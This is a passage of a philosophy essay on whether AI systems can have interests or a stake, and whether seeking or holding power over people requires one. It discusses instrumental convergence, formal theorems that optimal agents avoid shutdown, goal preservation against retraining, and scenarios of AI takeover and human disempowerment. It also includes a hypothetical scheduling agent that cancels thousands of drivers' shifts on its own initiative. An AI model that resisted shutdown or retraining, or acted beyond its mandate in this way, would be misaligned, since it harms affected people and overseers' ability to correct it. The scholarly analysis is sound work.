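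The claim about intelligence has been a poor guide to what engineers can build. Landgrebe recalled telling customers who asked for them that chatbots "won't work", because nobody could model this type of system properly. Two months after the interview, OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) reports that language models can now reason competently across many domains and, with suitable software around them, pursue complex tasks over long periods. Its most striking example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in tests found serious vulnerabilities in all major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attacks on them, almost always with no human guidance beyond the first instruction.

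The builders of these systems didn't need equations for a brain, though Landgrebe may well have been right that nobody has them. They trained large networks on text, and then by other methods, until the networks performed well. A calculator can likewise do a clerk's sums without containing a model of the clerk. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that none of this is intelligence in their sense, and there is no agreed definition of general intelligence to settle the matter. But if they did say that, their claim would no longer be a prediction about what machines will be unable to do.

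This weakens their claim about will without refuting it. The inference from "we cannot model it" to "we cannot build it" failed for conversation, so it cannot by itself show that nobody will build a machine with a will. Fluent conversation doesn't show that a machine has a will either. Thomson's summary contains a separate argument that algorithms are not the kind of thing that can want, and that the will behind AI belongs to the people who make and use it. An algorithm, understood as a list of steps, wants nothing, but the question is whether the running system, with its memory and tools, can want anything. The claim that the will belongs to people is stronger. When a chatbot answers a question, we can explain the answer without assuming that anyone but the person who asked wants anything. That explanation becomes less complete as the system makes more of the choices itself.

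### Machines that have to look after themselves

Some people who accept that present machines don't care think engineers could build ones that do. Anthony Chemero, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued in 2023 that language models "don't give a damn", in Haugeland's phrase, because they have no living body to look after. He conceded that people might later build systems that care.

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, proposed designing robots around homeostasis, the regulation that keeps conditions inside an organism, such as its temperature, within the range it can survive. Most robots are rigid and sturdy, so little that happens around them threatens their working order. Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft materials that could tear, with sensors throughout the body to register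 damage and strain. Such a robot would have to keep its own condition within safe limits while it did other things. Information from its surroundings would then bear on its survival, which Man and Damasio hoped would give it something equivalent to feelings.

Such a robot would have much of what Boden found missing. It would have needs of its own, at least in the sense of conditions it must maintain, and these would constrain its other goals. It would also be adaptive and somewhat precarious. But it would not produce itself, so the enactive account would still distinguish it from a bacterium. A follower of Jonas could also say that its designers chose its vulnerability, like its other features, for their own purposes.

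That last objection is weaker than it seems, because the origin of a need does not settle whose need it is. Farmers have bred cows for milk for thousands of years, and a cow's hunger is still its own. It remains uncertain whether the robot would mind being torn or would only register the tear and act on it, and the sensor readings would be the same either way.

### Desires without a body

In all the arguments so far, having something at stake requires a body or the ability to feel. Some philosophers think a system can have interests without either. Whether it can depends largely on what makes a life go well. On hedonist theories, it is pleasure and the absence of pain, so a system that feels nothing has no interests. On desire theories, it is getting what one wants. On objective-list theories, it is having certain goods, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, whether or not one enjoys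 them.

Desire theories offer the most direct case for machines having interests, provided that machines have desires. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar distinguish two ways of treating desire as a disposition. On the first, wanting something is partly a disposition to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening, so wanting requires the capacity to feel. On the second, wanting something may just be a disposition to bring it about, which a machine might have.

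Reinforcement learning trains a system by making actions that earned a numerical reward more likely. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that systems trained this way meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can act for reasons. A system that acts for reasons is a better candidate for having desires than a torpedo is. But it may not want the reward itself. Its trainers use the reward to change it, and it may end up aiming at something else that went along with high scores.

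According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini hold that leading theories of well-being and of mental states together predict that certain AI systems may have well-being, and so interests, without being conscious. These systems include language agents, which combine a language model with software that gives it memory, plans and tools. If wanting is a disposition to act, an agent disposed to organize a party wants to do so, and on a desire theory of well-being, things go better for it when the party takes place.

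If desires are just dispositions to bring things about, the desire theory can attribute interests to too many things. A thermostat set to 20 °C is disposed to bring the room to that temperature. If that counts as a desire, we harm the thermostat by opening a window. Defenders can require more, for instance that the system also has beliefs and finds new means when the usual ones fail. A language agent can meet these requirements and a thermostat cannot. But people who tie interests to feeling will say that no amount of flexibility makes it bad for a system to have its dispositions frustrated, and the desire theory alone gives them no reason to change their minds.

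Another argument bases interests on function. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014), the philosopher John Basl described what he called "teleo interests", which a thing has because it is organized toward certain ends. If a plant has an interest in water on this basis, some machines may have interests too. Basl argued, however, that people need not concern themselves with such interests even if current machines have them.

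Parisa Moosavi is more skeptical. In *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?* (2023), she granted that an intelligent machine could in principle have a good of its own, but argued that ordinary artifacts have none and that machine learning brings them no closer to it. Learning makes a system better at a task, just as sharpening makes a knife cut better, but neither improvement has to benefit the thing improved. Her argument is a useful caution against inferring interests from ability, though it doesn't address desire theorists, who infer interests from wants.

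### Persons without feeling

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar approach the question through political membership, using John Rawls's conception of the person from *Political Liberalism*. Rawls counts someone as a full member of society if they have two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding, applying and acting from fair terms of cooperation. The second is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine with no feelings could in principle have both. They do not think today's systems do, and they expect the powers to appear only if engineers deliberately design for them.

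The second power concerns stakes. The obvious objection is that it is confused to speak of a machine's own good, however complex the machine, just as it is confused to say that calculating a profit instead of a loss is good for a spreadsheet. The first reply is that this objection assumes a disputed theory of welfare. An artist can devote her life to her work without caring whether she is happy, and her life still goes better by her own standards when the work succeeds. A machine without feelings could likewise aim to learn as much as possible or to help the needy.

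A critic may answer that the artist finds her work absorbing, whereas nothing engages the machine. If nothing resonates with it, its supposed goods are not *its* goods. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that resonance might mean a fit between a good and the agent's other values, which a machine could have. They add that this kind of worry was meant to protect people from philosophers who tell them what is good for them, so it would be paternalistic to use it against an agent that has stated and revised its own aims.

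The charge of paternalism assumes part of what is in dispute. Overruling someone about her own good is paternalistic because there is someone to overrule, and the critic doubts that a machine is someone. The better part of the reply to the critic is the requirement that a machine be reliably disposed to let its stated aim guide it across a wide range of circumstances, which rules out a spreadsheet with "my goal is profit" typed into a cell.

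Their most important claim is that membership does not depend on welfare. On their reading of Rawls, a citizen's claims have force because she sets her own ends, and the strength of her feelings adds nothing. This contradicts an argument one could build from Aristotle, that only a being capable of happiness could belong to a state and hold office in it. They list "powers and prerogatives of office" among the things that might benefit a machine whose conception of the good was to advance science. Such a machine would have a reason to want office, and might have a claim to be considered for it, even if it felt nothing about either. Whether it would have a *stake* depends on whether the success of its own projects is enough to give it an interest.

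### Four systems compared

Four cases make the differences between these theories easier to see: a bacterium swimming toward sugar, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C, a cleaning robot that returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and a language-model agent that runs an online shop. The agent has a budget of $1,000, pays for its own computing out of it, and stops running when the money is gone.

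All four are exposed to loss, but they can lose very different things. If the bacterium starves, nobody can revive it. The robot's owner can recharge it after a month without power, though she may also scrap it. When the agent runs out of money, its operators can keep its memory files and resume later, and the same language model continues to serve other customers. It isn't obvious what has been lost, or what has lost it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that only something that persists could be a person, so their candidate is the model together with its memory and other software, not the model alone.

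The theories disagree most about interests. On the enactive account, the bacterium has the strongest claim to having interests because it regulates the process that produces it. The robot regulates its own charge but does not produce itself, and the thermostat regulates only the room. The agent's claim is weak, since it maintains an account balance while technicians maintain its hardware. A desire theory nearly reverses this order. The agent has the best claim because it can pursue an aim by many different means, such as cutting prices or finding a cheaper supplier, and the bacterium has little that looks like a desire. On a hedonist theory, none of the four has interests unless it can feel.

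Concern is the hardest to establish. If any adaptive regulation counts as concern, the bacterium has it and the robot comes close. If concern requires feeling, the thermostat and the robot almost certainly lack it, the bacterium probably lacks it too, and people disagree about whether the agent has it. Experiments that test whether agents avoid shutdown cannot settle that disagreement alone, because a system could avoid shutdown to finish its task without minding being shut down.

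| System | Exposure to loss | Interest | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, and its death is final | Yes on the enactive account | Only if adaptive regulation is enough |
| Thermostat | Yes, its owner can replace it | Only if having a function is enough | No |
| Recharging robot | Yes, though a flat battery is reversible | Perhaps, if having functions is enough | Only on a very thin notion of concern |
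| Agent with a budget | Yes, though operators can save and restart it | Perhaps, if flexible pursuit of a goal is a desire | Disputed |

On the enactive account, the bacterium has a stake, but it has no power over anyone. It has a little power *to*, since it can swim and digest sugar. But it gives no commands, so nobody can obey it and it cannot rule. An outbreak of plague can empty a town, but the people who flee are not obeying the bacteria, any more than they would be obeying a flood, even though the bacteria have an interest in food. A stake is therefore not sufficient for power over others. This is consistent with premise 2, which requires only that a ruler *must* have a stake, but a machine with interests would not be a ruler, or even powerful, just because it had them.

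The agent, by contrast, can offer a photographer $200 for pictures of the shop's products, and she takes pictures she would not otherwise have taken. If we set aside Dahl's restriction to human beings, the agent has a small amount of power over her, although the money came from its owners. She would take the same pictures for the same fee whether the agent wanted them, only had the goal of selling more, or had nothing at stake at all.

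## The case that having a goal is enough to seek power

The shop agent's offer gets the photographer to work whether or not the agent cares if she accepts. Several writers on AI risk make a similar claim about seeking power. They hold that a system seeks power if it has a goal, works out that power would help, and acts on that conclusion. It doesn't have to care, and nothing has to go well or badly for it. If they are right, the last step of the stake argument fails, because it assumes that only someone who cares whether he rules can seek to rule.

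People sometimes seek power without caring about the power itself or the goal it serves. Suppose a market inspector's rule book requires him to get every stall closed by six, but a few stallholders ignore him. He asks the council for the authority to fine them because he can't do what the book requires without it. He is seeking power over the stallholders, although he doesn't care about closing time or about fining anyone. He may still be asking because he cares about something else, such as doing his job properly. The claim about machines is that they can seek power without caring about anything.

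### From goals to means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in papers published in 2008 and 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) restates and tests it. The argument distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. A robot cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips when it is switched off, so almost any final goal gives it a reason to keep running. Money, information and computing power also help with most goals.

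Bostrom called such instrumental goals convergent because reaching them raises an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. If so, we could predict part of what a machine will do without knowing its final goal. Bostrom also held that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so a very capable machine might have almost any goal.

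Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told Nautilus that an intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realize it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He said it will therefore "derive this goal" even if nobody supplies it. A machine with only this reason to survive would have no reason to keep running once its task was done, whereas a person usually wants to go on living after finishing a project. The argument therefore does not support Hinton's other claim that chatbots want to survive "like we do".

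### Carlsmith's version

Power played little explicit part in Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers, but it was the central concept in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He defined power, roughly, as anything useful in a given environment to many kinds of agents, whatever their goals. On this definition, it is unsurprising that agents with very different objectives have a reason to get power.

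Carlsmith also limited the argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that promote their objectives. They also have what he called strategic awareness, which means that they can predict about as well as a person what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning them off, and that they use these predictions in their plans.

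A thermostat does not meet these conditions because it does not plan. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request also fails to meet them, unless it chooses what to write in order to promote an objective of its own.

None of the conditions mentions feeling or concern. Carlsmith required only that a system behave enough like something with objectives for the same predictions to hold, not that it "actually" have them. He contrasted such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. Contamination does not adapt when a cleanup crew changes its methods.

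Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking is narrower than the everyday one. As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes it, it covers only active efforts to gain and keep power that the designers did not intend and that come from problems with the system's objectives. A trading program that makes its owners rich, as they asked, does not count, though it seeks a kind of power in the ordinary sense. Carlsmith also did not think dangerous power-seeking was inevitable. It is one step in his six-step argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he put the probability of that catastrophe at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later.

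The idea that goals come before feelings also has support outside the debate about catastrophe. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions, including representing one's surroundings, having goals, planning and learning. They list affect, or feeling, among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum that maps a room both count as agents to a modest degree.

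A follower of Haugeland would answer that nothing has goals unless it gives a damn. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales takes this objection seriously but doubts that it is decisive, because a system might be goal-driven in some other way that is enough to raise the worry about takeover.

### From power to, to power over

Carlsmith's definition describes *power to*, which an agent can gain without getting power over anyone. In an example from Tarsney, some friends are ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and each is so meek that she would go along with whatever another suggested. Each can therefore get any pizza she chooses, so they all have complete power and nobody loses any. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and will not defer to one another.

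Something must therefore connect the goal with other people. Suppose a system's task is to preserve a university's sound recordings for a century. The tapes are in a damp basement and the system cannot move them itself, so it needs to be able to get staff to do it. That gives it a reason to seek power over people in Dahl's sense, though being able to send a polite request may be enough. It has a further reason if the dean wants to spend the archive's budget on something else, because the dean's power to decide is then an obstacle, and being able to change or block the decision would help.

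Even then, the system may do better by bargaining with the dean than by controlling him. Neither case gives it a reason to *rule*, because it could get everything it needs by paying, persuading or deceiving people who never take orders from it. Bales makes a similar distinction on a larger scale, arguing that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI.

### A theorem about options

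Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to formalize the idea. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states, actions that move an agent from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an agent following an optimal policy gets as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

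For a given reward function R, the value V* of a state is the total that an optimal policy collects from there on. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as, in essence, the average of this best attainable value over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The E stands for the average. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

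For example, an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to one final state. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can enter any of three final states. Once the agent enters a final state, it stays there forever. Each final state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses a door based only on these rewards.

Behind the left door the agent gets whatever is there, which is 1/2 on average. Behind the right door it can pick the best of three. The chance that all three rewards are below some number x is x³, so the average of the highest is

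∫₀¹ x · 3x² dx = 3/4.

The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1). The formula gives the same figures, a power of 1/2 for the left-hand state and 3/4 for the right-hand room. All four final states are equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are behind the right door, so the highest reward is there three times in four.

The second figure does not depend on the uniform draw. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, can be distributed among the four final states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward behind the right door. Turner and colleagues used this kind of count to say what "most" reward functions favor. Roughly, they proved that if one branch contains a copy of everything another branch offers, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the larger branch as favor the smaller.

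Shutdown is like the left door, because an agent that has shut down can go nowhere else. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) studied a toy environment of this kind. They found that, for every reward function, avoiding shutdown gives the best average reward in at least three-quarters of that function's rearrangements. They suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

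The theorem doesn't require the agent to care about anything. The rewards could stand for paperclips or cured patients, and the result would be the same whether the agent enjoyed reaching its final state or felt nothing. But an action "seeks power" in the theorem merely by leading to states with more power, so a robot that picked the right door by tossing a coin would be seeking power too. Seeking in the ordinary sense requires something like Carlsmith's planning, where the agent takes the right door *because* of what it can do behind it.

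The result also concerns optimal policies, not trained systems. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than picking one at random. They only conjectured that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* credits later work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar with extending the case to agents that learn a goal, but it judged the evidence from working systems weak at the time.

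### How little follows about actual goals

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing that power would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

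Thorstad is right that the gap is wide, but a machine with no stake would still be seeking power if it sought only a modest amount. He readily admits that he hopes to be paid every month. A machine that tried to secure a monthly budget because the money would help with its task would be seeking power of an ordinary kind.

His example is also awkward for the stake argument. He stays out of the bank because he cares about things besides money. According to the stake argument, having no concerns is a reason machines will not seek power, but in his example concern is what holds someone back from seeking it. A machine without concerns would lack this restraint, unless its goals included a substitute.

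Thorstad objects that the theorem counts rearrangements of an agent's values, which tells us little about what a particular agent will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, but makes him no more likely to commit any. Likewise, an AI system that has learned its values from reasonably good training is not a random draw from all their possible rearrangements.

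This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't settle how good the training is, and some of Thorstad's evidence on that point is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. A model's answer about an imagined case may differ from what an agent does in the middle of a long task.

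He also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In the corridor example, let the left door lead to 100 final states in which the agent counts different numbers of sheep. The best outcome is now behind the left door 100 times in 103, so most agents should go in and stay there. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that the 100 states hardly differ in any way that matters to its goal, but that reply relies on what the goal is about rather than on the number of states.

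According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that a few reasonable constraints on what artificial agents may desire leave very few convergent goals. A tendency to keep options open may be one of them, but disempowering people need not serve it, because a world with fewer agents to deal with may offer fewer options. Gallow also warns against making the argument true by definition. If power just means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then it is trivial that power helps. Carlsmith's definition is close to this one, and avoids the problem only because we can check whether particular things, such as money or continued operation, help with most objectives.

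### When power is worth pursuing

Tarsney tries to state exactly how much of the idea still holds. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. He then assumes that we know almost nothing about what the agent wants. Every outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, and it could have any pattern of preferences except indifference among all outcomes.

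Under these assumptions, if one path offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that path also lets the agent improve on the other's lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually meets the first condition, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, and so keeps every lottery it would have had if destroyed.

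The formal theory comes closest to requiring a stake in its exception for indifferent agents. An agent to which all outcomes are equal has no reason to prefer one option to another. But in Tarsney's model, an agent counts as preferring an outcome if its choices consistently favor it, so a machine can have preferences even if nothing matters to it. AlphaGo counts as preferring to win because its choices consistently favor winning, whatever losing is like for it.

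Tarsney finds that no general measure of power will predict what agents do when neither of two paths offers everything the other does, as is the case in many real choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first path lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect (worth 1) and one terrible (worth 0) gets an expected value of 1 on the first path, by ruling out the terrible outcome, and 5/6 on the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three terrible gets 1/3 on the first path and 1/2 on the second. The two agents prefer different paths, so we cannot say which path the more power-hungry agent would take without knowing something about their goals.

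The more power an agent could gain, the more confidently we can predict that it will seek it. The power to bring about nearly any outcome would tempt almost every agent of this kind, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. The prediction is much weaker in a world with many strong competitors, where no agent can hope for that much power and trying is very risky. Tarsney adds that an agent might simply be averse to seeking power, as some people are.

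Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligent agents reason this way. She told Nautilus that people don't. Someone fetching coffee for a friend does not first try to gather all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop her.

That is true, but the person does take her wallet, and if the café is closed she looks for another. She seeks only the small amount of power the errand requires, because one cup is enough, more money would not improve it, and she has other things to do. Mitchell's remark is therefore a reason to doubt that a machine's goals will be open-ended and pursued regardless of anything else. Bales explains that people assume this because having more money usually helps more with a goal, so a system might never have enough. Even so, he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. How much power a system seeks depends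 on how much would help it achieve its goal, and a great deal would help with a goal such as "make as much profit as possible."

Another dispute, which Southan, Ward and Semler took up in 2025, is whether a rational agent must protect its goals. The usual argument that it must is that a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will resist having that goal changed to making as few as possible, since the change would probably mean fewer paperclips. One reason to doubt this is that an agent that has given up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. For example, someone who loses interest in the piano and stops practicing isn't being irrational.

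An agent has a clearer reason to keep its goal when it sees the change coming. A pianist who badly wants to master a sonata has a reason to refuse a pill that would end her interest in music. But if an agent can rationally give up its goals, a capable machine need not resist retraining, and it loses one motive for seeking power over its operators. It would still have reasons to acquire money or information for its current task.

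### Whether the word "want" matters

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask whether Stockfish, a leading chess program, "wants" to win. Their answer, according to an essay in The Hinternet, is "That's between you and your dictionary." The essay calls this a retreat, because alarmed writers used to predict that machines would develop malign intentions and now insist that it is irrelevant whether machines do. It argues that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case still makes sense only if machines somehow become conscious, and that whether they do, and whether they want anything, "matters predictively".

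You can predict how Stockfish will respond to an attack on its queen by asking what a very strong player who wanted to win would do. This method fails away from the board. A person who wanted badly enough to win might try to distract her opponent, and would object if someone closed the laptop in the middle of the game. Stockfish does neither, because its calculations cover only the position on the board. This explanation does not depend on whether Stockfish is conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore cannot rely much on Stockfish as an example. They have to show that future systems will pursue goals in the wider world and take people and off switches into account.

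The essay is right that our predictions should depend on whether a machine wants to survive as an end in itself or only as a means to doing its job. Suppose a machine learns that a newer model will replace it and do the job better. It has a reason to resist if its own survival is a final goal, but not if it has kept itself running only because the job required it.

But they differ in their goals, and they would differ in the same way if neither felt anything. To show that consciousness also matters, the essay's side needs a case in which two systems with the same goals, beliefs and abilities act differently because one of them feels something. Perhaps only a being with feelings would form new aims that nobody had set for it, which is close to Meek's suggestion that initiative requires some form of desire. If so, feeling would greatly affect what machines do. If a machine without feelings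 could form such aims too, this case would not help the essay's side.

Defenders of the stake argument can also make its extra premise true by definition, by reserving the word "seek" for those who mind whether they succeed. A machine that opened new accounts each time its operators froze the old ones, and copied its files whenever they tried to delete them, would then not be seeking power, but it would be just as hard to stop.

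## The case that power needs no holder with a stake

Lazar sets three conditions for having power over people. A machine that nobody can stop meets one of them, and it meets the other two if it can substantially affect people and could have done otherwise. None of the conditions requires the machine to gain or lose anything. Other writers go further and argue that people can live under power that no agent holds. Their view conflicts with Lazar's, because he believes that agents ultimately exercise all power. Neither view is about rule in particular, but rule is a kind of power, so anyone who accepts either view needs a special reason to think that a ruler must have a stake.

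### Effect and control

According to Lazar, one party can affect another by harming or helping her directly, changing her options, or changing what she believes and wants. A system that shifts each voter's choice by a fraction of a percent has hardly any power over a given voter, but it may decide a close election. On his account, the system need not be sentient or a moral agent.

A speed camera affects drivers substantially, since a driver photographed often enough can lose her license. But it applies a fixed rule, and the road authority can switch it off at any time. Under Lazar's conditions, the camera is only a tool, and drivers are subject to the power of the authority that installed it.

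A video platform's recommender chooses what millions of people see next. It learned to do this from data on what people had watched, so no engineer wrote the rule that put a given video in front of a given viewer. But engineers chose the goal, such as keeping people watching, and they can change it. Lazar therefore says that the people who design such systems exercise power over the users. Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk can affect millions or even billions of lives by adjusting a feed.

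Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to assign its drivers' shifts. One night the agent attributes late deliveries to tired drivers, and within ten minutes it cancels 3,000 of the next morning's shifts and gives the routes to a contractor. The developer gets an alert an hour later and shuts the agent down. By then the contractor's drivers have accepted the work, so the shutdown doesn't restore the day's pay that the company's drivers lost.

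Control therefore has to be over something in particular. The developer decides whether the drivers will face this agent next week, but only the agent decided who would work that morning.

The same distinction helps with a puzzle in Lazar's account. He calls ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users, although their developers can retrain or withdraw them, just as a platform can change its recommender. Nobody checks a chatbot's answers before users see them, but nobody checks individual recommendations either, so that can't be the difference. It would be more consistent to say that in both cases the company has power over what the system generally does, while the system has some power over what happens to a particular user, if it could have done otherwise.

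### Doing otherwise

That proviso matters because many things affect people and are beyond anyone's control. If the brakes of a parked truck fail at the top of a hill, nobody can stop it, and it may kill someone at the bottom. The truck has no power over that person, because it could not have done anything else.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system can do otherwise, in the sense that matters, if we can't explain its behavior without treating it as an agent that chooses between options because of its beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a state that represents how things are, and a desire as a state that represents a target or ranks possible targets. Neither definition mentions feelings or having something to lose.

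List argues that a computer program can have alternatives even if each step follows from the one before, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. A complete description of the shift agent's circuits may leave only one thing it can do next, while a description of its goals and its beliefs about the drivers can leave several. Similarly, a description of someone's wishes leaves open choices that a complete description of her brain might not.

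The agent's goals must also make a difference to what it does. The agent would not have cancelled the shifts if it hadn't had the goal of reducing late deliveries, and with that goal it would still have cancelled them in similar circumstances, for instance if there had been slightly fewer parcels.

A thermostat fails List's test because we can describe it as a switch. List says a chess computer fails too, because a function that assigns one move to each position explains everything it does. But he acknowledges the possible objection that if we need the program's goal to write down that function, the explanation may still depend on the goal.

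It is also unclear who has to find the agent's goals indispensable. A scientist with a full record of the network's activity could perhaps explain every cancelled shift without mentioning goals, and then the agent's power over the drivers would seem to depend on how good our science is. One answer is that the scientist's explanation would omit the fact that the agent would have looked for another way to reduce late deliveries if it had been unable to cancel shifts. On this reading, a system can do otherwise if it pursues a goal flexibly, and it doesn't need a stake in the goal to do that.

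A fixed rule can stay in force after the people who controlled it are gone. Lazar mentions car leases enforced by a program that disables the car when the driver misses a payment, which increases the bank's power over her. If the bank collapsed and nobody could control the program, it could go on disabling cars. It would still have a large effect on drivers, but it would only do what its rule requires. By Lazar's conditions, neither the program nor the defunct bank would then have power over the driver, yet she would be no better off.

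### Losing power without gaining a ruler

People can also lose power without anyone else gaining power over them. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment that AI might cause. In *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

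Domination requires something that has illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach does not dominate players who have agreed to his decisions and benefit from them. But domination doesn't require a ruler in Weber's sense. Bales suggests that AI systems might get their way through economic pressure and manipulation, neither of which depends on giving orders.

Incapacitation can happen even if nothing has power over people. If AI systems bought up most of the world's farmland and electricity for their own projects, people might go hungry even though no machine had told them what to do. No single system would have to take much. Bales compares many systems, each taking a little, to locusts that strip an area of its plants.

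Disenfranchised people might even be comfortable. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. Nobody gives people orders, but they have no say in most of what happens. Bales thinks that incapacitation and disenfranchisement are more likely if some systems have goals that cover long periods and large scales. A system whose goal is to give one piece of stock-market advice in the next minute has little use for the world's farmland.

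Bales's argument also gives some unexpected support to the idea that rulers need something from the people they rule. He points out that AI systems have a reason to control people only if they are strong enough to do it and still have either a use for human labor or human resistance to worry about. A system far more capable than that would have little reason to rule anyone. Hegel's master and Simmel's tyrant also needed other people, but they cared about what they got, whereas a machine might need people only as a means to its goal. People would be no safer without a ruler, because a machine with no use for them has one less reason to leave them their farmland.

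### Companies

People already live under the power of agents without feelings. A company can dismiss thousands of workers without feeling anything, although its managers may be troubled by it. List argues that corporations can pass the same test as AI systems. Economists explain firms' behavior by treating them as agents that choose among options to make a profit. List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who acknowledges that corporations can look like puppets of outside forces but argues that they act for their own reasons.

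According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Pettit count a group as an agent only if it has certain shared beliefs, attitudes and intentions. The students in a lecture hall could drive the professor out if they all got up at once, but that possibility doesn't put her at their mercy. It would be different if they had agreed to drive her out the next time she gave an unexpected quiz.

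A defender of premise 2 can reply that a company's members supply the stake. Shareholders want dividends, managers want bonuses, and some of them care about the firm itself. But a company may do something its members don't want. Suppose three directors have agreed to close a factory if it is losing money and nobody will buy it. Anna believes both. Ben agrees that it is losing money but expects a buyer. Carla agrees that nobody will buy it but thinks it is making money. If the board votes on each question separately, majorities of two to one find that the factory is losing money and that nobody will buy it, so the company closes it even though two of the three directors think it should stay open. List and Pettit have used cases like this to argue that a group can hold a judgment that most of its members reject.

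All three directors may care a great deal about the factory, but the order to close it doesn't express what most of them want for it. Someone who thinks power requires a stake can reply that they all wanted the company to follow its procedure. But if such an indirect stake is enough, it is also enough for a machine whose owners want it to make money, and the machine's own indifference no longer rules out its having power.

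If it isn't enough, then only the people behind the company ever had power over its workers. That view is possible but awkward, because a woman who works there for forty years may outlast every director and shareholder it had when she joined, and the company can still dismiss her.

### Rule by nobody

The workers know that there is a board, but Arendt thought that people under a fully developed bureaucracy may find no one who can answer for what happens to them. In *On Violence* (1970) she called this rule by Nobody. She concluded that it is the most tyrannical form of government, because a tyrant is traditionally a ruler who does not have to account for what he does.

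Suppose a man's disability payments stop. The clerk says the computer decided, the software company says it followed the ministry's instructions, and the ministry says it applied a formula in the law. The legislators who voted for the formula never thought about cases like his. People obeyed commands at every step, but nobody wanted his payments to stop.

Arendt was complaining about a lack of responsibility, so her phrase refutes premise 2 only if taken literally. People can avoid responsibility while having a great deal at stake. The clerk wants to keep his job, and the minister wants to stay within her budget.

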